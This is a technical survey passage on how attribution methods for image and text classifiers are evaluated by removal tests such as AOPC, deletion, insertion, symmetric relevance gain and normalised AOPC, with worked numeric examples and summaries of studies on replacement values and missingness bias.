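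| Sufficiency | Only top share kept | Intact text | Token deleted | Class probability | Average drop | Lower |
| Soft comprehensiveness | All tokens at once, top ones most | Intact text | Random zeros in the embedding | Class probability | Normalised drop | Higher |
| Soft sufficiency | All tokens at once, top ones least | Intact text | Random zeros in the embedding | Class probability | 1 minus normalised drop | Higher |
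| Descriptive accuracy | Most relevant first | Intact sample | 0 or a no-op | Class score | Score after $k$ removals, or AUC | Lower |
| PGI | Top $k$ changed | Intact table row | Noise added to the value | Class probability | Average absolute change | Higher |
| PGU | All but top $k$ changed | Intact table row | Noise added to the value | Class probability | Average absolute change | Lower |
| Input flipping, removal | Most or least relevant first | Intact text | Word dropped | Logit | AUC | Lower for most relevant first, higher for least |
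| Input flipping, insertion | Most or least relevant first | Empty text | Word dropped | Logit | AUC | Higher for most relevant first, lower for least |

A logit is the model's raw score for a class, before the last step converts the scores into probabilities.

PGI and PGU use the absolute change in probability, so a rise counts as much as a fall. In the other tests, a rise after removing a top-ranked feature makes the result worse. An attribution that ranks strong evidence against the class near the top can therefore do well on PGI and badly on deletion.

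### AOPC and the area under the curve

AOPC and the deletion score are the same measurement with opposite signs. If both use the same steps, the output for the intact input appears in every term of the AOPC sum and can be taken outside it:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big] = f(x) - \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

The right-hand side is $f(x)$ minus the average of the MoRF curve. Since $f(x)$ doesn't depend on the attribution, the method with the highest AOPC on a given model and set of images always has the lowest average, so a paper that reports both is reporting the same result twice.

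The exact numbers still vary with the convention. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the step before any removal and divides by the number of removals. This raises the AOPC of the correct order in the three-input model $0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c$ from 0.575 to 0.767. An area gives less weight to the two end points. This can't change the ranking of methods on a full curve, because all orders share those points, but it can on a curve that stops early.

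### Insertion as removal in reverse

Suppose an attribution ranks $n$ features from 1 (highest) to $n$. Insertion starts with every feature replaced, and after $k$ steps it has restored features 1 to $k$. LeRF removal starts with the original input and replaces the lowest-ranked features first, so after $n - k$ steps it has replaced features $k+1$ to $n$. The model receives the same input in both cases. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve read from right to left, and the areas under them are equal.

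Schnake and colleagues' results show this equality. On 170 sentences from film reviews, LRP had an area of 0.14 both when they removed the most relevant words first and when they inserted the least relevant words first. When they reversed both orders, the area was 6.49 for both removal and insertion. The areas for random order differed slightly between removal and insertion, as they would if each test used new random orders.

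Sufficiency uses these inputs too, because keeping only the top $k$ words is the same as inserting them into an empty text. Edin and colleagues therefore define sufficiency as the AOPC for LeRF removal. DeYoung and colleagues' version averages over a few rationale lengths, usually up to 50 per cent of the words, so it covers only the first half of the insertion curve. The two versions can rank methods differently.

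The identity requires a full curve, matching steps and the same replacement value in both directions. RISE's default settings break the last condition, because deletion replaces pixels with grey while insertion starts from a blurred copy. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, separates the two choices and gets four tests:

| | Replacement is zero | Replacement is blur |
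|---|---|---|
| Start from the original and remove | Remove (RISE's deletion) | Blur |
| Start from the altered image and restore | Insert | Sharpen (RISE's insertion) |

"Insert" is the reverse of LeRF removal with zeros, and "Sharpen" is the reverse of LeRF removal with blur. RISE's two scores differ in both direction and replacement value, which affects the combined score from *Poly-CAM*, insertion minus deletion. If both used the same replacement value, a random order would score zero on average. With RISE's defaults, it scores the random-order area for blur minus the one for grey, which is positive whenever blur leaves the network more evidence than grey does.

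### Redundant features and two different winners

Even with one replacement value, deletion and insertion can favour different rankings. Take the model

$$f = 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.3c + 0.1d,$$

with all four inputs at 1 and a replacement value of 0. Inputs $a$ and $b$ are redundant, because either alone is enough for the full 0.6. The table compares two rankings.

| Step | Deletion: a, b, c, d | Deletion: a, c, b, d | Insertion: a, b, c, d | Insertion: a, c, b, d |
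|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The order $a, b, c, d$ scores better on deletion, where lower is better, and $a, c, b, d$ scores better on insertion. Removing $a$ has no effect until $b$ is also removed, so for deletion it is better to rank them next to each other. For insertion, restoring $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is back, so it is better to restore $c$ next.

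The Shapley values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.3, and that of $d$ is 0.1. Both orders are consistent with these values, so the same attribution can win or lose either test depending on how the software sorts tied features. Lowering the weight of $c$ to 0.29 makes its Shapley value smaller than those of $a$ and $b$. The resulting order still wins on deletion but loses on insertion, with 0.616 against 0.674.

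Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out the mathematics behind such cases. They split the model's output into main effects, which involve one feature, and interactions, which involve several, all measured from the baseline input. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\max(a,b) = a + b - ab$, so the example becomes

$$f = 0.6a + 0.6b - 0.6ab + 0.3c + 0.1d.$$

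In deletion, a term disappears when the first of its features goes. In insertion, it appears only when the last of its features arrives. If the output for the baseline input is zero, the average outputs on a full curve are

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_u \Delta_u\, \mathrm{first}(u), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_u \Delta_u\,\big(n + 1 - \mathrm{last}(u)\big).$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is the value of the term involving the features in set $u$, and $\mathrm{first}(u)$ and $\mathrm{last}(u)$ are the earliest and latest positions of those features in the ranking. For the order $a, b, c, d$, the deletion formula gives $(0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 2 - 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 3 + 0.1 \cdot 4)/5 = 0.50$, as in the table.

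In an additive model, each term has only one feature, so its first and last positions in the order are the same. The deletion and insertion areas then add up to $f(x)$, and the same order is best for both tests. The tests can favor different orders only when features interact.

Hama and colleagues show that sorting features by their Shapley values doesn't always give the best order. It does for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, because removing the largest contributions first leaves the lowest possible sum at every step, and therefore the lowest output. In their experiments on two datasets, an approximation of Shapley values called Kernel SHAP did best overall, and Integrated Gradients came close with much less computation.

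### Probability, logit or accuracy

An attribution explains one output, but accuracy depends on which class has the highest score. Wang and Wang show that this mismatch can mislead even on a linear model. Their example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and three class scores: $2x_1 + x_2$, $\sqrt{6}\,x_1$ and $\sqrt{5}\,x_1$. Input $x_1$ contributes 2 to the score of class 1 and $x_2$ contributes 1, so a correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first. The last column of the table gives the probability of class 1 under softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities.

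| Input | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Class 3 score | Predicted class | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Without $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Without $x_2$ | 2 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 2 | 0.26 |

Removing the more important input leaves the label unchanged, but removing the less important one changes it. An accuracy curve would therefore give the wrong ranking the better result. Wang and Wang conclude that the test should record the class score (the logit) instead.

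The probability fails in the same way. It rises when $x_1$ is removed, because $x_1$ supported the other two classes even more strongly than class 1. Deletion, insertion and comprehensiveness record probabilities, so the objection applies to them whenever the attribution explains a logit. The simplest remedy is to compute the attribution for the same output the test records.

A logit can fall even though the model becomes more confident in the class, as in the example, where removing $x_1$ lowers the logit of class 1 from 3 to 1. When the model is already very confident, the probability hardly changes even if the logit falls a lot. With two classes and the other logit fixed at 0, a fall in the logit from 10 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

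### Curve length and ties

Stopping the curve early can change which order scores better. In the redundant-feature model, the orders $a, b, c, d$ and $c, a, b, d$ both have a deletion average of 0.50 over the full curve. After one removal, the second order scores better, because removing $c$ lowers the output to 0.7 and removing $a$ leaves it at 1. Samek and colleagues' region-perturbation runs stopped after 15.7 per cent of the image, whereas RISE's deletion continues to the end, so the two can disagree for this reason alone.

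Averaging over a full curve can also hide differences. Edin and colleagues suggest that models usually rely on a small part of a long text, so most removals have no effect. With a good ranking, the important words are removed first, and the later steps add little information but still count in the average.

Ties are common. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and a sorting program may then order those pixels by their position in the image. In the redundant-feature model, the six orders consistent with the Shapley values have deletion averages of 0.50 or 0.56 and insertion averages of 0.62 or 0.68. Averaging over all six orders gives 0.52 for deletion and 0.64 for insertion, regardless of how the program breaks ties. Another solution is to average the scores within each patch and remove whole patches, as in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI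 Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024).

### Random order and symmetric relevance gain

When features are removed or inserted in random order, a term with $m$ features contributes $\Delta_u/(m+1)$ on average to both the deletion and insertion scores. For the redundant-feature model, each score averages $(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/2 - 0.6/3 = 0.60$. An additive model would average 0.50, halfway between the first and last outputs.

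Hama and colleagues propose measuring the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. The line matches random order only if the interactions cancel out or are absent. In the example, the order $a, b, c, d$ is no better than the straight line on deletion but beats random order by 0.10.

Blücher and colleagues subtract random order directly. Let $R$ be the area for random order. They define the most relevant gain (MRG) and the least relevant gain (LRG), and add them to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

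$$\mathrm{MRG} = R - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R,$$

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{MRG} + \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}.$$

Higher values are better for all three. Blücher and colleagues use the names MIF and LIF (most and least influential first) instead of MoRF and LeRF. They also label a high MIF area as better in one formula of their preprint, which contradicts the definitions above and their own diagram.

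The tester doesn't need to run a random order to compute the SRG, because the random order cancels out. The SRG is then the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which Samek and colleagues had already defined as the ABPC in an appendix. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and note that later papers had not adopted the measure.

The SRG combines the two gains because each is limited in size. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the MRG can't exceed $R$ and the LRG can't exceed $1 - R$, so the two limits always add up to 1. When the replacement destroys the prediction quickly, $R$ is close to 0 and even a very good ranking of features gains little on MoRF. When the replacement does little damage, $R$ is close to 1 and even a very good ranking gains little on LeRF. Across 40 test set-ups, the researchers found 17 different rankings of methods with MoRF and 23 with LeRF, but only 7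 with the SRG.

The redundant-feature model shows what the sum leaves out.

| Order | MRG | LRG | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| a, c, b, d | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The SRG is the same for both orders, although each wins a different test. This follows from Hama and colleagues' decomposition. In a model with no interactions among three or more features, subtracting the deletion formula from the insertion formula gives

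$$\mathrm{SRG} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\,(n + 1 - 2p_i),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is its position in the ranking. Features with equal Shapley values can swap places without changing the SRG, and sorting by Shapley value always gives the highest SRG. In such models the SRG therefore measures how closely a ranking agrees with the Shapley values for the same replacement value. This makes it less surprising that Shapley values came first in Blücher and colleagues' own comparison, with an SRG of 0.47 against 0.35 for LRP. Their image networks have more complicated interactions, so the formula can explain the result only in part.

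For most models, the SRG also cannot come near its upper limit of 1, which requires a prediction that depends on a single feature among very many. In the redundant-feature model, no order can give an SRG above 0.12, so comparing SRGs from different models is not very informative.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC values across models, for example to show that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Four small models with all inputs at 1 show why such comparisons are unreliable. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can reach for each model. AOPC is divided by the number of removals, following the researchers' convention.

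| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so we know the correct attribution for both. The correct attribution scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies more heavily on one input. The best possible order for the third model scores lower than the worst possible order for the fourth.

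Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) rescales the result to the range that the model and input allow:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

After normalisation, the best order for removing features scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on every model. For sufficiency, which uses the LeRF order, 0 is the best score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can still give different best orders when features are redundant. In the model with $\max(a,b)$, the order $a, b, c, d$ has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while $a, c, b, d$ has 0.7 and 0.1.

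Edin and colleagues measured the limits on twelve text classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, all designs from 2018 or 2019. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the upper limit on AOPC was around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb film reviews. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Part of this gap may come from testing the RoBERTa model on a different kind of review from those it was trained on, but the whole gap would still affect any comparison of raw AOPC values.

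The researchers then checked how much normalising changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. On longer texts, the correlation for rankings of models was as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency. For rankings of attribution methods within one model, it never fell below 0.81. This difference makes sense because NAOPC shifts and stretches every method's score on a single text by the same amounts. The order of the methods can change only in the average over several texts, because normalising gives some texts more weight.

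Scores stayed low on some models after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDb but only 0.44 for the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, but they did not test this.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to find the limits. An exact search over $N$ features tries $N!$ orders, or 479 million for 12 words. The researchers therefore also use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best $B$ partial orders at each step. It needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for plain AOPC. A beam of 5 was enough on most datasets and took about a minute for a text of 100 features, but the news dataset AG-News needed a beam of 1,000. If the beam is too narrow, the search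 misses the true limits and the normalised scores are wrong. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, even a beam of 5 would need more than 12 billion runs, so the method is practical for images only if the tester removes large regions.

### Scores that compare sizes instead of an order

Correlation scores and infidelity also remove features, but they compare the size of each attribution score with the size of the resulting change in the output instead of following a ranking.

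- Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, remove one feature at a time, restore it before removing the next, and correlate the drops in the output with the attribution scores.
- Sensitivity-n, from Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, removes sets of $n$ features. An attribution satisfies it if the scores in every such set add up to the change in the output. Few attributions do, so in practice testers report the correlation between the two over random sets.
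- Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict for a random perturbation and the actual change. Lower is better.

These scores can contradict the removal tests. In the redundant-feature model, removing $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ one at a time lowers the output by 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 have zero correlation with these drops, even though breaking their ties the right way gives the best possible deletion order. Occlusion uses the drops themselves as scores, so its correlation is 1. But it ranks the features $c, d, a, b$. That order has a deletion average of 0.58, which is barely better than random, and an insertion average of 0.54, which is worse than random.

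Edin and colleagues point out that interactions between inputs can make it impossible to satisfy sensitivity-n for all set sizes at once. If a model outputs 1 when $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, removing either input alone changes nothing, so both scores must be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must also add up to 1. Infidelity can't reach 0 for this model either. If the test removes $x_1$, $x_2$ and both together equally often, the lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, when each input has a score of 1/3.

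## What replaces the removed features

Removal tests take features away, but a convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers to slide its filters across. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that such a network can't skip the removed pixels, so the tester has to replace them with other values. Decision trees and transformers can run with some inputs missing, but most of the image comparisons in earlier sections used convolutional networks.

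### What each replacement hides and adds

None of the usual replacements hides everything the pixels showed without adding something of its own.

| Replacement | What survives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The outline of the region, and anything that was already black | Dark shapes with sharp edges |
| Dataset mean | The outline of the region | Flat grey shapes with sharp edges |
| Uniform noise | The outline of the region | Speckle that real photographs don't contain |
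| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours | Soft patches without texture |
| Simple inpainting | Colours and lines that continue from the surroundings | Smears |
| Patch from another photograph | The outline of the region | Real objects and textures that don't belong there |
| Generative inpainting | Whatever the surroundings suggest | Invented but realistic content |

The usual argument for replacing removed features with zeros is that inputs near zero have little effect on a simple model. Jain and colleagues reply that the choice is still arbitrary if the model has additive bias terms or if the tester masks only part of the image.

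Another option is to fill each region with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this with seven other colourings, including black, white, pink and a random colour for each region. The region's own average hid less from the classifier than any single colour did, and the gap grew as the regions got smaller. Small regions are nearly uniform, so their average is close to the original, and for a single pixel the two are identical.

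Samek and colleagues chose simple inpainting because it avoids visible artefacts. Generative inpainting uses an image generator to paint in plausible content, but it takes much more computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced the ROAD test, reports that a generative network took too much computation to train on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

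*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to generators, using the wolf and husky classifier as an example. Suppose the model relies on the snow and the attribution correctly ranks the snow first. When the test removes some snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again, so the evidence stays. When the test later removes the animal, the generator may paint snow there too, which adds evidence. In another example, the test removed randomly scattered pixels for one attribution and a structured pattern of pixels for another. The generator rebuilt almost the same picture from both, so the two attributions would get similar deletion scores.

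### Two reasons for a falling output

An image with overwritten pixels is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The class score may fall because the removed pixels contained evidence for the class or because the network responds poorly to unfamiliar images, and a removal test measures only the combined effect. This would matter less if every ranking made the image equally unfamiliar, since all the methods would then be affected equally.

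Wang and Wang found that some rankings do more damage than others for this second reason. They ran pixel flipping on ImageNet photographs with six attribution methods and a random order, replacing removed pixels with zeros in one set of runs and noise in another. At the start of the curve, random removal lowered the class score surprisingly fast, and on VGG-16 it did so faster than Grad-CAM. The best attribution methods were the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. All three remove scattered pixels, as random order does, whereas the other three methods remove adjacent pixels.

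A second experiment combined the two patterns. Wang and Wang took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed $n$ of them at random. For example, with $N$ at 20,000 and $n$ at 10,000, they removed half of the highlighted area as scattered dots. They varied $N$ from 15,000 to 30,000, out of about 50,000 pixels in the image. The mixed order lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. Its advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the $N$ pixels were removed and disappeared when all of them were.

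The mixed order scores better even though it ignores Grad-CAM's ranking within the highlighted area and so uses less information about which pixels matter. Scattered holes should also hide less, because the neighbours of a missing pixel usually have similar colours. The class score therefore most likely falls faster because the dotted image is strange. The experiment can't prove this, because the scattered pixels also cover a wider part of the object than Grad-CAM's top $n$. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't change the area, scatter and number of pixels independently. The same effect may help explain why Elliott and colleagues' sharp maps did better on deletion than the blurred versions.

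The objection applies to text as well. Picard and colleagues summarise a related argument by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) that a model's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs depends partly on its random initial weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. Two sentiment classifiers that started from different random weights might agree on every complete review but disagree about a review with half its words blanked out. The same rationale could then have a different comprehensiveness in each classifier, even if both used the same words to judge the complete review.

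### Missingness bias in convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the blanked-out areas of an image rather than by what remains visible. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel patches and compared two models. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer that turns each patch into a token that also carries the patch's position, they dropped the tokens of the removed patches without replacing them.

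ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on whether the removed patches were random, the most relevant or the least relevant. These labels are unrelated to worms, but the blacked-out patches form a grid that looks like a crossword. ViT-S labelled the same altered images "flatworm" or "sea slug".

The same happened across 10,000 photographs. With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were unrelated in meaning to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original label much longer, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

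Jain and colleagues then tested LIME maps by removing the top-ranked patches and counting how many labels changed. For each model they used four maps: its own, one from a second copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, removing patches changed the labels at about the same rate whichever map was used. On ViT-S, removing patches ranked by the model's own map changed the labels fastest, followed by the second copy's map, while using the ResNet map or the random map had little effect.

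The paper attributes the ResNet result to missingness bias during the test. But LIME also blanks out patches to compute its scores, so the ResNet maps may have been poor. LIME maps computed for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours agreed on the top patches hardly more than random maps did. Either a faulty test or faulty maps would make LIME look no better than random here.

The comparison also changes both the architecture and the removal method. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than transformers when large areas were masked, so the architecture probably accounts for part of the difference. Training also affects the result. Blücher and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with standard training to one trained with a newer procedure that heavily alters the training images. The second model's confidence in the correct class stayed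 high even when flat grey patches covered much of the image. Jain and colleagues also reduced the bias in ResNet-50 by retraining it on images with black patches.

### When the attribution and the test share a baseline

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input, and a removal test needs a replacement value. Using the same values for both gives the attribution an advantage. For example, if feature $i$ of a linear model has weight $w_i$, value $x_i$ and baseline $x'_i$, Integrated Gradients gives it the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Replacing the feature with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. When $x'_i = r_i$ for every feature, the scores equal these drops, so no other removal order can lower the output faster.

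The earlier model $0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c$ outputs 0.77 when $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. With a baseline of 0, the scores are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.20, so the removal order is $a, b, c$. With a baseline of 0.5, the scores are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.10, so the order is $b, c, a$. The table shows the average output during removal, where lower is better.

| Attribution | Order | Removed features set to 0 | Removed features set to 0.5 |
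|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | a, b, c | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0.5 | b, c, a | 0.39 | 0.62 |

Each attribution does better than the other on the test that uses its own baseline. Both are correct about the model, because one measures contributions relative to 0 and the other relative to 0.5.

Picard and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models. If the test sets removed features to zero, then gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible deletion score. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are best when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the features.

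The second proof appears to have a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. In the example above, adding 0.5 to $a$ raises it from 0.77 to 1.02. The gradient ranks $a$ first, but the best order for lowering the output is the reverse of the gradient's. The broader point still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights, whereas with zeros it also depends on the feature values. The proof also doesn't match the paper's experiments, which replace the pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. In a linear model, replacing features with this noise has the same average effect as replacing each one with 0.5.

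Blücher and colleagues used Shapley values on ResNet-50 to measure the advantage of having the same replacement strategy in the attribution and the test. They computed the values with four strategies and tested each version with all four, using both the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) and the MoRF gain. The matching version came first in six of the eight comparisons and was at most 0.0015 behind in the other two. Shapley values achieved the winning SRG of 0.47 with simple inpainting in both the attribution and the test. Computing the values with the dataset mean instead lowered the SRG to 0.40, which still beat LRP, so matching the strategies improved the score but didn't decide which method won.

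### Information removal against distance from the training data

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements. They call the replacement a "baseline", although it is part of the test, not the attribution. Five replacements were flat colours, two were noise, two shuffled the pixels, and two scrambled the image's frequency components. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement on deletion, but much less on insertion.

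To find out why, they measured how much information each replacement removes and how far it moves the image from the training data. They measured the information removed by how far the network's logits fall as the replacement covers more of the image. For the distance from the training data, they used Deep-kNN, which compares the network's internal activations for the altered image with those for the training images and records the distance to the nearest one. Because this distance is based on activations, an image that looks ordinary to a person can still be far from the training data.

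The existing replacements showed a trade-off. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data, and those that kept the images close to it left more information in them. Part of this trade-off may come from using the logits to measure how much information was removed. If being unlike the training data lowers an image's logits by itself, a replacement that moves images further from that data will also seem to remove more information.

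They also gave the network images made up entirely of the replacement. With most of the eight replacements they tried, the network confidently predicted some class. An image that looks empty to a person may therefore still contain evidence for the network, and a deletion curve may end on an image that biases the network towards certain classes.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion gives stable rankings because it starts from a completely replaced image, which is out-of-distribution whichever replacement is used. A map scores well if restoring its top pixels quickly makes the image look normal to the network, and the same maps tend to do this with all the replacements. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still out-of-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. They conclude that insertion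 mainly reflects how the network handles out-of-distribution images, and that its stable rankings are no reason to trust it.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranking depends on where the curves of different methods diverge, which may not be where most of the area lies. A good deletion curve is high only at the start, so most of its area comes from nearly intact images. A good insertion curve rises early, so its area also includes a contribution from images that are still missing large parts. The stability also didn't fully carry over from the ResNet to a vision transformer, where insertion depended much more on the replacement. In a linear model, the theory gives insertion no advantage, since the best order changes with the replacement for both tests.

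Picard and colleagues draw two requirements from these results. The replacement should depend on the model, because different networks treat different pictures as empty. It should not depend on the photograph, or it may restore the evidence, as the generator did with the snow. They therefore search for an image that produces no activation in the network's last hidden layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\rVert_2^2$$

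Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer. The search represents the image by its frequencies, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns these back into pixels. The strength $r$ of each frequency stays fixed at its average over the dataset, which keeps the result closer to a natural image. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns lie. If it succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros, and the logits come from that layer's bias terms alone. The search produced a different image for each of nine networks trained on ImageNet.

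On the ResNet, this replacement removed more information than the others did for a given distance from the training data. That is an improvement on the two measures, but the search almost guarantees it for a completely replaced image, because zero activations keep the logits low and limit the distance to the nearest training image. The guarantee does not extend to partly replaced images, which the network processes during most of the test. Picard and colleagues also concede that the search may not find the best solution. Neither measure shows whether the new replacement ranks attribution methods more accurately.

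### Reliability and agreement across 40 set-ups

Blücher and colleagues judge a replacement by how well the network still recognises the image after random regions are removed. Their reliability score is the area under the curve for random removal, the $R$ in the formulas for the relevance gains. They record the probability of the original class rather than the highest probability of any class, because the highest probability would also be high if the network confidently misclassified the altered image as a crossword puzzle.

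Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had the highest $R$ on both copies of ResNet-50. Pasting in regions from random training photographs gave a low $R$. Each pasted region looks natural by itself but doesn't match the rest of the picture. Flat colours and pasted regions worked better with a few large regions, while both kinds of inpainting worked better with many small ones, because small gaps are easier to fill. On the researchers' measure of typical variation, the choice of replacement changed $R$ by 0.188, the number of regions by 0.074, the model by 0.055 and the shape of the regions by 0.037.

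Blücher and colleagues also compared diffusion inpainting with dropping tokens in a vision transformer. Both gave similar $R$ values and similar internal activations, although only inpainting fills the removed region with new content. They see this as an argument for diffusion inpainting.

Picard and colleagues make almost the same measurement as Blücher and colleagues, who interpret a high output after replacement as a sign of reliability, but they interpret it as a sign that information has survived. Either can be true, since the network may handle gaps well or the replacement may have restored what the tester wanted to remove. $R$ is high in both cases, so diffusion inpainting would get a high $R$ on the husky photograph even if it only painted the snow back.

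The 40 set-ups combined five replacements, four region counts from 25 to 5,000, and the two copies of ResNet-50, with 100 photographs. The results for three methods show how much the replacement matters:

| Place | MoRF, pasted regions | MoRF, diffusion | LeRF, pasted regions | LeRF, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
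| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

Switching from pasted regions to diffusion moves Integrated Gradients from first place to last under MoRF, and from last to first under LeRF. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone who wants to promote a method could choose the set-up where it wins.

MoRF rankings agreed with one another across set-ups with high $R$, while LeRF rankings agreed best across set-ups with medium $R$. When $R$ was low, random order beat established attribution methods on both tests, which fits Wang and Wang's results. The correlation between $R$ and the consistency of the rankings was 0.79 for MoRF but only 0.45 for LeRF. For LeRF, the number of regions correlated slightly better with consistency, at 0.53.

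The SRG gave far fewer different rankings than either order alone, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its scores also varied less. Across the 40 set-ups, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for the SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain.

Picard and colleagues could not reproduce this agreement. They computed the SRG for 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements and found the rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had tested only replacements that remove little information. This explanation is doubtful because the pasted regions had sharply lowered the network's confidence. The larger number of methods may also have contributed, since 12 methods can be ranked in far more ways than six. So far, the evidence supports using the SRG to get consistent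 rankings only for the five replacements and six methods in the original study.

### Strange inputs and the model's actual behaviour

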